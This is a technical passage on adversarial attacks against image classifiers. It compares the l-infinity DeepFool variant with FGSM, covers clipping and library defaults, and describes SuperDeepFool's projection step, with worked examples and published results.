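With more pixels the effect can be much larger. The ratio $\|w'\|_1 / \|w'\|_2$ is 1 if the gradient has a single nonzero coordinate and $\sqrt{n}$ if all $n$ coordinates are equally large. For a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, so two classes at the same $\ell_2$ distance can differ by a factor of up to 55 in $\ell_\infty$ distance. The $\ell_\infty$ variant therefore favours classes whose gradients spread over many pixels.

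Its perturbations also change pixels that hardly matter. Suppose a rival class is 2 behind on a CIFAR-10 image, and its gradient has size 0.19 in half of the 3,072 coordinates and 0.01 in the other half. The two versions of DeepFool then take these steps, with changes in pixel levels out of 255:

| Version | Change in the steep half | Change in the flat half | $\ell_2$ length of the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
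| $\ell_2$ DeepFool | 1.74 | 0.09 | 0.268 |
| $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.361 |

The $\ell_\infty$ variant changes each input coordinate in the flat half, where the gradient is small, by as much as each one in the steep half, although the flat half supplies only 5% of the required change in the logits. Compared with the $\ell_2$ version, this lowers the largest change to any coordinate by about 5% but makes the perturbation 35% longer in the $\ell_2$ norm.

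### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

On a real network, $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool runs the same loop as the $\ell_2$ algorithm, with these replacements for the class selection and the step:

$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq \hat{k}(x_0)} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}})$$

Within each step, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount, but the signs may differ from one step to the next. If the first step has length 5 and signs $(+, +, -)$, and the second has length 1 and signs $(+, -, -)$, the sum is $(6, 4, -6)$, so the second pixel value has moved less than the others. On a network this can happen to many pixels at once, particularly when the nearest class changes between iterations.

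A perturbation that changes coordinates by unequal amounts is probably not the shortest in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient component has changed by the perturbation's full $\ell_\infty$ length, in the direction of that component's sign. If one of these coordinates had changed less, changing it further would cross the boundary without increasing the largest change, so a shorter perturbation would also reach the boundary. The corresponding condition for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation is that it meets the boundary at a right angle.

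When the signs of the gradient coordinates stay the same throughout the region, the variant can be more accurate than its $\ell_2$ counterpart. In the hyperbola example, with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 - 1$ and the starting point $(2, 1)$, the first $\ell_\infty$ step lowers both coordinates by 0.333 and the second by another 0.048, for a total of 0.381. The true $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.382, and further steps would converge to exactly that value because both gradient coordinates are positive everywhere in the square around the starting point. The $\ell_2$ steps converged to a point about 1% too far away. With the usual overshoot, the $\ell_\infty$ loop stops after two steps at a length of 0.389.

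The loop sometimes fails to change the label. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used both versions of DeepFool to track the average margin of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images while a network trained. Whenever DeepFool found no adversarial example, they added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again until it did. The length of the resulting perturbation is an upper bound on the margin only if it includes the noise. In both norms, the average margin rose sharply after the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then fell gradually under ordinary training.

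### Pixel limits and rounding

These formulas don't account for the range of valid pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a pixel already at 1 cannot get brighter, so clipping the image to the valid range cancels any upward step there. The logit difference then rises by less than the formula predicts, and clipping can move the image back across the decision boundary.

Suppose the image in the three-class example is $(0.5, 0.9)$ and the logits are affine. The $\ell_\infty$ step towards B leads to $(0.786, 1.186)$, which is clipped to $(0.786, 1)$. The second coordinate has risen by only 0.1, so B's logit is again below A's, by 0.74. From the clipped point, the formula gives a distance of 0.106 to B and 0.094 to C. The next step therefore goes towards C and ends at $(0.88, 1)$, where C ties with A. The perturbation now has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.38, a third more than the original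 formula predicted. No valid image reaches B by raising these two values, because B's logit is still 0.1 below A's at $(1, 1)$. The formula gave a short distance to B at the second step only because it included the gradient of the second coordinate, which could not rise further.

Clipping only once, after the loop, may return an image with its original label, whereas clipping inside the loop lets later steps make up for the part of the perturbation that clipping removes. CleverHans, which offers only the $\ell_2$ version, clips at every iteration before it tests the label. After the loop, it lengthens the perturbation by the overshoot and clips again without another test. ARES, a robustness library with an $\ell_\infty$ version, does the same. Near a curved boundary, the longer perturbation could in principle move the image back into its original class.

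Both libraries also sum the steps without clipping and clip only the resulting image. In the example, the running total for the second coordinate is 0.286, but the image has moved by only 0.1. If a later step lowered that coordinate by 0.1, the total would be 0.186, still more than 0.1, so the clipped image would not change.

Rounding causes a separate problem. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) notes that a perturbation can be too small for an image with 8 bits per value to capture. A single $\ell_\infty$ step is especially vulnerable because all its coordinates have the same size, so if that size is less than half a pixel level, rounding to whole levels erases the entire perturbation.

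### Library defaults

Published results for "DeepFool" can come from noticeably different implementations. Foolbox, a widely used attack library, has separate attacks for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, with the same defaults for both. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a single DeepFool attack with no setting for the norm.

| Library | Norms on offer | Maximum steps | Classes considered | Overshoot |
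| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foolbox | $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 50 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | no choice | 100 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| CleverHans | $\ell_2$ | 50 | 10 | 0.02 |
| ARES | $\ell_\infty$ (default) and $\ell_2$ | 50 | all | 0.02 |

Defaults also change between versions. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents an older release, gives a maximum of 100 steps. Papernot and colleagues advise researchers to report the library version and every setting, since high accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak.

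The overshoot affects both the length of the perturbation and the number of steps. If the steps are the same, an overshoot of 0.000001 gives a perturbation almost 2% shorter than an overshoot of 0.02. But with the smaller overshoot, the loop may have to get much closer to the boundary before the lengthened point crosses it. In the example $x^2 - 2$ from $x = 2$, a loop that tests the lengthened point at every iteration needs four steps with 0.000001 and two with 0.02.

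Limiting the number of candidate classes can cause larger errors. In CleverHans the ten candidates include the predicted class, so the code compares nine rivals. These are all the rivals on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they are only the nine with the highest logits out of 999. In the three-class example, C has a slightly higher logit than B. If the code considered only the rival with the highest logit, it would step to C and return an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.38 instead of 0.286. According to Foolbox, a small number of candidates is usually sufficient and much faster.

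ARES computes gradients for all classes, and its documentation restricts the attack to tasks with few classes. However, the code resets the smallest distance each time it moves to another class, so it steps towards the last rival class in the list even when another class is nearer. If the network predicts the last class in the list, the recorded distance is infinite. Margins measured with this code could be far too large.

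A research implementation on Hugging Face avoids this mistake. It compares all the rival classes, and at every iteration it applies the overshoot and clips the image before testing the label. By default it then runs 50 rounds of binary search along the straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, which removes most of the excess length from the overshoot. The function returns the last point tested, which may lie on either side of the boundary. The difference is negligible when measuring distance, but an accuracy computed from these images could count some successful attacks as failures.

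### Stopping after one step

Adversarial training needs a new perturbation for every image in every batch, so the number of iterations matters. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli use a version of $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool that always stops after the first iteration, whether or not the label has changed. They write it as DF$^\infty$-1, where the superscript gives the norm and the number after the dash gives the iterations. Without a number, the loop runs until it finds an adversarial example. If $DF(x)$ is a single $\ell_\infty$ step from the image $x$, the perturbation is

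$$\delta = (1 + \eta)\, DF(x) = (1 + \eta)\, \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}),$$

with $\eta = 0.02$ in their experiments.

This always changes the label on an affine classifier, unless pixel limits interfere. It may fall short on a curved boundary, as the first step does in the example $x^2 - 2$ from $x = 2$.

The random-start form first draws a point in the $\varepsilon$-ball, takes the DeepFool step from there, and clips the total back into the ball:

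$$\delta_0 \sim \mathcal{U}\left([-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n\right), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left( \delta_0 + (1+\eta)\, DF(x + \delta_0) \right)$$

$\mathcal{U}$ means that each coordinate of $\delta_0$ is drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8 pixel levels and the lengthened step is 6. If two coordinates start at $+5$ and $-5$ and both move up, the first would reach 11 and is clipped to 8, while the second ends at $+1$. The coordinates of the perturbation therefore no longer have equal sizes, even after a single step. The step length also depends on the distance from the random point to the boundary, which may be longer or shorter than the distance from the image.

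The equation for the plain version contains no $\varepsilon$, so it does not keep the perturbation inside the ball. But Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that training with the plain version succeeds or fails depending on $\varepsilon$, which suggests that their code also limited its perturbations to the ball.

Neither equation uses the true label. If the network already misclassifies a training image, the step moves the image away from the predicted class, and the nearest boundary may be the one with the true class. The perturbation could then correct the mistake and give the network an easier training example than the original image.

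## How DeepFool's step differs from the gradient-sign step

Like the fast gradient sign method, $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool takes a step by computing a gradient with respect to the image, keeping only its signs, and moving every pixel value by the same amount. But the two attacks differentiate different functions and choose that amount differently, and with more than two classes they can also move in different directions.

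### Deriving FGSM from the loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. If that is right, a linear approximation of the loss should be enough to find adversarial examples. Writing $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, the approximation is

$$L(x + r, y) \approx L(x, y) + g^\top r.$$

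The first term doesn't depend on $r$, so the attack only has to make $g^\top r$ as large as possible with no coordinate of $r$ above $\varepsilon$. By Hölder's inequality, $g^\top r$ is at most $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. It reaches this value if every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives FGSM:

$$r = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

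The derivation of $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool instead uses the same inequality to find the smallest perturbation that raises a logit difference by a fixed amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used this calculation to explain why tiny input changes can have large effects on the output. If a linear function has $n$ weights with an average absolute value of $m$, a sign step of length $\varepsilon$ changes its output by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. In the CIFAR-10 example from the previous section, a rival class was 2 behind and the average gradient was 0.1 over 3,072 coordinates. An FGSM step of 8/255 would raise that class by 9.6, almost five times the gap.

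The gradient-sign attack worked well on the networks of the time. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%.

### With two classes, only the length differs

Suppose the network has only two classes and classifies the image correctly. Let $f'$ be the other class's logit minus the predicted class's, and let $w'$ be the gradient of that difference. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then

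$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{f'}\right), \qquad \nabla_x L = p\,w',$$

where $p$ is the probability of the other class. Since $p$ is positive, it doesn't affect the signs, and the two attacks take the steps

$$r_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w'), \qquad r_{\text{DF}} = \frac{|f'|}{\|w'\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w').$$

If the logits are affine, DeepFool's step is exactly the shortest one that reaches the boundary, and FGSM's is exactly the one that increases the loss most within the $\varepsilon$-ball. Goodfellow and colleagues point this out about FGSM for logistic regression, the affine two-class case. They trained such a classifier to tell threes from sevens, and an FGSM step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

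The loss gradient would give a poor estimate of the distance, though. In the three-class example with class B as the only rival, $f'_B = -2$ and $w'_B = (3, 4)$. The loss is 0.127 at the image and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ at the boundary. Linear extrapolation from the loss gradient predicts that the loss will reach 0.693 after a sign step of 0.679, but the boundary is actually at 0.286. The loss is nearly flat where the network is confident and gets steeper towards the boundary, whereas the logit difference in this example is linear. FGSM avoids the problem because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but DeepFool has to calculate a step length, so it differentiates the logits.

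There is some evidence that logits are close to linear over such distances in real networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the logits of their maxout network were visibly piecewise linear. This result comes from a single image and an early type of network, so it doesn't show how well the approximation holds in general.

### With more classes, the directions can differ

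For any number of classes, Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logit gradients. In the notation used here,

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla f_k.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of all the other $p_k$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\right).$$

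If the network classifies the image correctly, the predicted class is $y$, and each bracket is the vector $w'_k$ that DeepFool uses. FGSM therefore follows the sign of $\sum_k p_k w'_k$, the sum of these vectors over all the rival classes, weighted by probability, whereas DeepFool follows the sign of only the $w'_k$ for the class with the nearest linearised boundary.

Often this makes no difference. In the original three-class example, class C has $f'_C = -1.9$ and $w'_C = (5, 0)$. The probabilities are about 0.778 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.116 for C, so the loss gradient is

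$$0.105 \times (3, 4) + 0.116 \times (5, 0) \approx (0.90,\ 0.42).$$

Both coordinates are positive, so FGSM moves along $(1, 1)$, as $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool does. Only the length matters:

| Step along (1, 1) | $f'_B$ | $f'_C$ | Prediction | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | −1.9 | A | 0.25 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | −1.3 | −1.4 | A | 0.42 |
| DeepFool with overshoot, 0.291 | 0.04 | −0.44 | B | 0.99 |
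| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.6 | B | 1.99 |

The shorter FGSM step does not change the prediction. The longer one covers 75% more than the 0.286 needed to reach the boundary, and it produces twice the loss of DeepFool's step.

Now replace C with a class that is further behind and has a different gradient, $f'_C = -2.5$ and $w'_C = (-6, 1)$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is $2/7 \approx 0.286$ to B and $2.5/7 \approx 0.357$ to C, so DeepFool still moves towards B along $(1, 1)$. The new probabilities of B and C are 0.111 and 0.067, and the loss gradient becomes

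$$0.111 \times (3, 4) + 0.067 \times (-6, 1) \approx (-0.07,\ 0.51).$$

The first coordinate of the loss gradient is now negative. Class C is less probable than B, but its slope in that coordinate is twice as steep and has the opposite sign, so its term outweighs B's in the sum. FGSM therefore moves along $(-1, 1)$, where B's logit difference rises by 1 per unit and C's by 7. It first crosses a boundary at 0.357, which is 25% farther than the minimum distance. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM fails on this image even though the ball contains an adversarial example.

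FGSM also fails to maximise the loss here. At a length of 0.3, the loss is 0.62 along FGSM's direction, $(-1, 1)$, but 0.75 along $(1, 1)$. The logits in this example are affine, so the error comes entirely from linearising the loss. As the image moves towards B, B becomes more probable and should count for more in the sum, but FGSM uses the probabilities at the starting point.

These weights depend on the scale of the logits. If all the logits doubled, DeepFool's step would stay the same, because $|f'_k|$ and $\|w'_k\|_1$ would both double. But B would become 2.7 times as probable as C instead of 1.6 times, and FGSM's direction would change to $(1, 1)$. If the logits were scaled up further, FGSM would move toward the rival with the highest logit, which may not be the nearest one.

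At an extreme logit scale, the loss gradient almost vanishes. A small gradient doesn't by itself hinder FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. But Croce and Hein point out that finite-precision arithmetic can round the gradient to exactly zero, and then FGSM doesn't change the image, however large $\varepsilon$ is. They found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again. DeepFool differentiates the logits directly, so this kind of rounding doesn't affect it.

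### Labels and backward passes

The table sets out the remaining differences along with those above.

| | FGSM | $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function differentiated | Cross-entropy loss | Logit difference $f'_k$ of each rival class |
| Direction | Sign of the weighted sum over all rivals | Sign of $w'_k$ for the nearest class |
| Length | $\varepsilon$ for every image | $\lvert f'_k \rvert / \lVert w'_k \rVert_1$, different for each image |
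| Label | True class | Class that the network predicts |
| Cost | One backward pass | One backward pass per candidate class, at each iteration |

The choice of label matters only for images that the network misclassifies, where it can reverse the direction of the step. Suppose the true class in the original three-class example is B, and the network wrongly predicts A. FGSM is designed to raise the loss for B, and the gradient of that loss is about $(-2.1, -3.6)$, so it moves along $(-1, -1)$ and makes the mistake worse. DeepFool moves along $(1, 1)$ into class B, which corrects the mistake.

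DeepFool also needs more computation than FGSM, which takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass for its gradient. On CIFAR-10, each DeepFool iteration compares nine rival classes, so it takes one forward pass for the logits and nine backward passes, one for each logit difference. Three iterations therefore take 27 backward passes.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stop after one iteration to keep the cost comparable to that of FGSM. Whether it is comparable depends on how the code finds the nearest class. If it computes all nine gradients separately, one weight update takes the following passes, including the forward and backward pass of the update itself:

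| Attack used in training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| DF∞-1, all nine rivals | 2 | 10 |
| DF∞-1, one rival | 2 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 8 |

One-step DeepFool needs more backward passes than seven-step PGD when it uses all nine other classes, though far fewer forward passes. Using only the one with the highest logit reduces the computation to that of FGSM, but the step may then move towards a boundary that isn't the nearest.

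Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a framework for comparing attacks, that many attacks make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others make several through restarts or internal searches, so limiting all of them to the same number of iterations favours those that make more passes. They limit the number of passes instead, using code that wraps the network, records every forward and backward pass, and stops the attack at a set total.

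### One DeepFool step under a budget

Adversarial training at a fixed radius normally keeps every perturbation inside the $\varepsilon$-ball. For one-step $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool without a random start, this has a simple effect. All the coordinates with a nonzero gradient have the same absolute value, so clipping them to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ shortens them equally and leaves the signs alone. The result is a sign step with a capped length:

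$$\delta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ (1+\eta)\,\frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_1}\right) \mathrm{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}})$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 8 pixel levels and the usual overshoot of 0.02, the two attacks use these lengths, in pixel levels:

| Estimated distance to the boundary | DF∞-1 | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.04 | 8 |
| 6 | 6.12 | 8 |
| 7.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |

The cap applies whenever the estimated distance is at least $\varepsilon/1.02$, or about 7.84 levels. When there are only two classes and the image is correctly classified, DF∞-1 and FGSM then produce the same perturbation. They differ only on images closer to the boundary, where DF∞-1 takes the shorter step. How much the two attacks differ during training therefore depends on the share of images with small estimated margins, which changes as the network learns.

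With more than two classes, the two methods may also step in different directions, whether or not the cap applies. In the modified three-class example with a budget of 0.3, DF∞-1 takes a step of 0.291 along $(1, 1)$ and changes the label, while FGSM uses the full 0.3 along $(-1, 1)$ and does not change it.

The formula doesn't cover the random-start version, because the coordinates of that perturbation differ in size. FGSM with a random start works the same way, except that its step has a fixed length $\alpha$.

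### The size and time comparisons of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on two MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and two ImageNet classifiers (CaffeNet and GoogLeNet). For FGSM, they used the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the network misclassified 90% of the altered images. In the table below, a perturbation's size is its length divided by the image's length in the same norm, averaged over the test images. The $\ell_2$ columns use $\ell_2$ DeepFool and the $\ell_\infty$ columns use the infinity-norm variant. Each pair gives DeepFool first and FGSM second, and each ratio is FGSM's size divided by DeepFool's.

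| Network | $\ell_2$ size | Ratio | $\ell_\infty$ size | Ratio | Time per image (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 / 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 2.6 | 110 / 20 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 / 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 2.8 | 50 / 10 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 / 0.12 | 5.2 | 0.008 / 0.024 | 3.0 | 1,100 / 180 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 / 0.13 | 4.3 | 0.015 / 0.028 | 1.9 | 220 / 50 |
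| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 / 0.035 | 13 | not reported | | 510 / 50 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 / 0.047 | 25 | not reported | | 800 / 80 |

In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool's perturbations were several times smaller than FGSM's, and the researchers conclude that FGSM only coarsely approximates the minimum perturbation. They also tested an older attack that solves a series of optimisation problems for each image. On the four smaller networks, its perturbations were 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's, and its running time ranged from over 2 seconds to over 50 seconds per image.

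The $\ell_2$ ratios are unfair to FGSM, because a sign step is designed to be short in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and has nearly the largest $\ell_2$ length that the $\varepsilon$-ball allows. On MNIST, where most of each image is blank, changing all 784 pixels by 0.26 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 7.3. Even the shortest sign step that reaches a flat boundary is longer in $\ell_2$ than DeepFool's projection. The difference is about 25% if the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution, and it grows as the gradient concentrates on fewer pixels. For the four networks with both measurements, the ratios are 3.5 to 5.2 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 1.9 to 3.0 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

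The $\ell_\infty$ comparison also makes FGSM look worse than it should, because it measures the two attacks differently. DeepFool's figure is an average of distances measured separately for each image, while FGSM's is a single $\varepsilon$ large enough to fool 90% of the images, so the images that are hard to fool determine it. Suppose ten correctly classified images have margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 pixel levels, and both attacks move every image in the best direction. DeepFool's average is 5.5, but FGSM needs an $\varepsilon$ of just over 9 to fool nine of the ten, so it looks about 1.6 times worse although the directions are identical. The effect is larger when the margins are more uneven. If they follow an exponential distribution, the ratio is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which is within the range the paper reports.

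Two details of the procedure favour FGSM. Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation may already count towards the 90%, and images that are still classified correctly at $\varepsilon$ count as needing $\varepsilon$, although they may need more. LeNet on CIFAR-10 has the highest clean error of the four smaller networks (22.6%) and also the lowest $\ell_\infty$ ratio. This is consistent with the first detail, but four networks are too few to show that the error rate is the reason.

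These tables support the conclusion that DeepFool measures the margin of an individual image far better than a single $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset does. They don't show how much of the gap comes from better directions and how much from fitting the length to each image. A fairer test would give FGSM its own length for each image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes such a search over $\varepsilon$ and notes that the result may not be minimal, because it only searches along the sign direction. In the modified three-class example, this search would return 0.357 instead of 0.286. With two classes and affine logits, it would match DeepFool exactly.

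Cinà and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks in general. They argue that success rates at one radius and median perturbation sizes don't allow a direct comparison between the two families. Instead, they record the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each image and compare the resulting curves of robust accuracy over all radii.

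DeepFool took 4 to 6 times as long as FGSM on the four smaller networks, which ran on a laptop without GPU acceleration, and about 10 times as long on the ImageNet networks, which ran on a GPU. Computing 999 separate gradients per iteration would probably have taken longer than that, so the ImageNet runs presumably considered fewer classes. FGSM's times appear to cover one perturbation at a given $\varepsilon$, but not the search for the $\varepsilon$ that fools 90% of the images.

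### Why a larger epsilon need not fool more images

We can choose the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fools 90% of the images only if some $\varepsilon$ does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that on some datasets they could not reach 100% with FGSM, even with a very large $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded that almost any sufficiently large $\varepsilon$ fools the classifier if the direction is right, citing a plot for a single MNIST digit.

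The claim of Goodfellow and colleagues is correct for affine logits without pixel limits. Let $s$ be the sign vector that FGSM follows from a correctly classified image. The product of $s$ with $\sum_k p_k w'_k$ is the $\ell_1$ norm of that sum, which is positive unless the gradient is zero. At least one of the products $s^\top w'_k$ must therefore be positive, so the logit difference of that class keeps rising along the line and eventually passes zero. The image can't return to its original class further along the line, because the region of that class is convex and a straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it.

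Real networks have curved boundaries, so the line can re-enter the region. Suppose that after a sign step of length $t$, the only rival's logit difference is

$$f'(t) = -t^2 + 4t - 3.$$

It is positive only between $t = 1$ and $t = 3$. FGSM succeeds with $\varepsilon = 2$ but fails with $\varepsilon = 4$, because the longer step passes through the adversarial region and out the other side. DeepFool approaches from the near side, with total lengths of 0.75, 0.975 and 0.9997 after its first three steps, and the overshoot then takes it across the boundary at about 1.02. DF∞-1 stops short of the boundary at 0.765, so the label doesn't change. A single step of either attack can therefore fail on a curved boundary.

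Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed the same pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples. After catastrophic overfitting, about 20% of the full step fooled more test images than the full step. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020) measures how much the loss gradient changes between the start and end of an FGSM step. If it changes a lot, the direction that raised the loss at the original image may no longer raise it at the end of the step, and FGSM, unlike PGD, can't change direction along the way.

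The valid pixel range also limits the gradient-sign step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 pushes every value with a nonzero gradient to either 0 or 1, and any larger $\varepsilon$ produces the same image after clipping. If the network still gives that image its original label, increasing $\varepsilon$ further won't change the label.

On ImageNet, success can level off long before that point. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of about 63% to 69% under FGSM for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 pixel levels. For a network like that, no $\varepsilon$ in this range would meet the 90% criterion.

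## How close DeepFool comes to the smallest perturbation

DeepFool's perturbations were several times smaller than FGSM's in the 2015 tests, but they could still be much larger than necessary. The true minimum is infeasible to compute for a large network, so researchers check whether DeepFool's output has the properties that a minimum must have, and whether slower attacks find a smaller perturbation.

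### Two properties of a true minimum

The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation ends on the decision boundary, so shortening it leaves the label unchanged. If the boundary is smooth, the perturbation meets it at a right angle and is therefore parallel to the gradient of the logit difference at that point.

A perturbation can have both properties without being the smallest. If the predicted class fills a circle of radius 10 and the image lies 4 from the centre, the nearest boundary point is 6 away and the farthest is 14 away, but the lines to both points meet the circle at right angles. A perturbation that fails the first test is certainly too long. Failing the second test is slightly weaker evidence, because the nearest point may be a corner of the boundary with no single normal, or the limits on pixel values may rule out the perpendicular direction.

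Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool for both properties. To test whether its perturbations end on the boundary, they computed them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 and scaled each one by factors between 0.2 and 1. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, the share of fooled images would have dropped sharply as soon as the factor fell below 1. The sharp drop came only near 0.9, so many perturbations still fooled the network when shortened by almost a tenth.

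The usual overshoot of 2% accounts for only a small part of this, since removing it shortens the perturbation by only about 2%. Most of the excess probably arises because DeepFool stops at the first point with a different label, without checking how far past the boundary that point lies. If the logit difference rises faster along the step than the linear approximation predicts, the step ends well inside the other class, as in the one-dimensional example where a single step was 21% too long.

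The second test measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint. A cosine of 1 means the two are parallel. The average was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a wider residual network with 28 layers. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbation is almost parallel to the boundary where the two meet.

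The paper is not entirely clear about where the gradient was taken. It first describes shortening each perturbation until it ends on the boundary, but the averages use the gradient at the unshortened endpoint. If the gradient changes quickly beyond the boundary, using the unshortened endpoint may make the angle look worse than it is.

### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool adds a correction for the angle. It lets DeepFool find a point in another class and then asks how far the original image would be from the boundary if the boundary were flat and passed through that point. The version that its developers recommend works as follows:

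1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes, and call the result $\tilde{x}$.
2. Compute $w$, the gradient at $\tilde{x}$ of the new class's logit minus the original class's logit.
3. Replace the total perturbation by its projection onto $w$:

$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

4. If the network gives $x$ its original label, return to step 1 and continue from $x$. Otherwise stop.

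The projection multiplies the length of the perturbation by the cosine of its angle with $w$, so a cosine of 0.2 shortens it by 80%. This often moves the image back into its original class, and DeepFool then has to find the boundary again from a better starting point.

In the hyperbola example, with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 - 1$ and the starting point $(2, 1)$, DeepFool's two steps gave a perturbation of length 0.4890, which is 1.2% more than the true distance of 0.4831. Projecting this perturbation gives the point $(1.855, 0.538)$, where the output is slightly negative, so the label has changed and the algorithm stops. The projected perturbation has length 0.4837, which is 0.1% more than the true distance.

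However, the projection doesn't remove DeepFool's overshoot. If the endpoint includes the usual 2%, the plane through that endpoint lies beyond the boundary, and the projected perturbation has length 0.493.

The algorithm above is SDF(∞,1). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating the two operations, such as SDF(1,3), which takes one DeepFool step and then three projections. The sizes and gradient counts below come from a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, and the cosines come from the two residual networks. The mean sizes appear only in the 2023 preprint by Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues. The 2024 version keeps the medians and the gradient counts.

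| Attack | Mean $\ell_2$ size | Median $\ell_2$ size | Gradients per image | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.17 | 0.15 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SDF(1,1) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 22 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SDF(1,3) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SDF(3,1) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| SDF(∞,1) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

SDF(∞,1) shortened the mean perturbation by 35% but needed 2.3 times as many gradients. Repeating the projection gave worse results. The developers suggest that extra projections may undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary, and they prove that repeated projection alone can shrink the perturbation to zero. Even the best version has an average cosine of only 0.72 to 0.80, so SuperDeepFool's results may not be minimal either.

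### How much too long the perturbations are

The 2024 paper adds DeepFool, which the preprint had left out, to most of its comparisons with other attacks. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations. FAB (the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack) and FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) are slower attacks, explained in the next part of this section.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | FAB | FMN | DeepFool ÷ SuperDeepFool |
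| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
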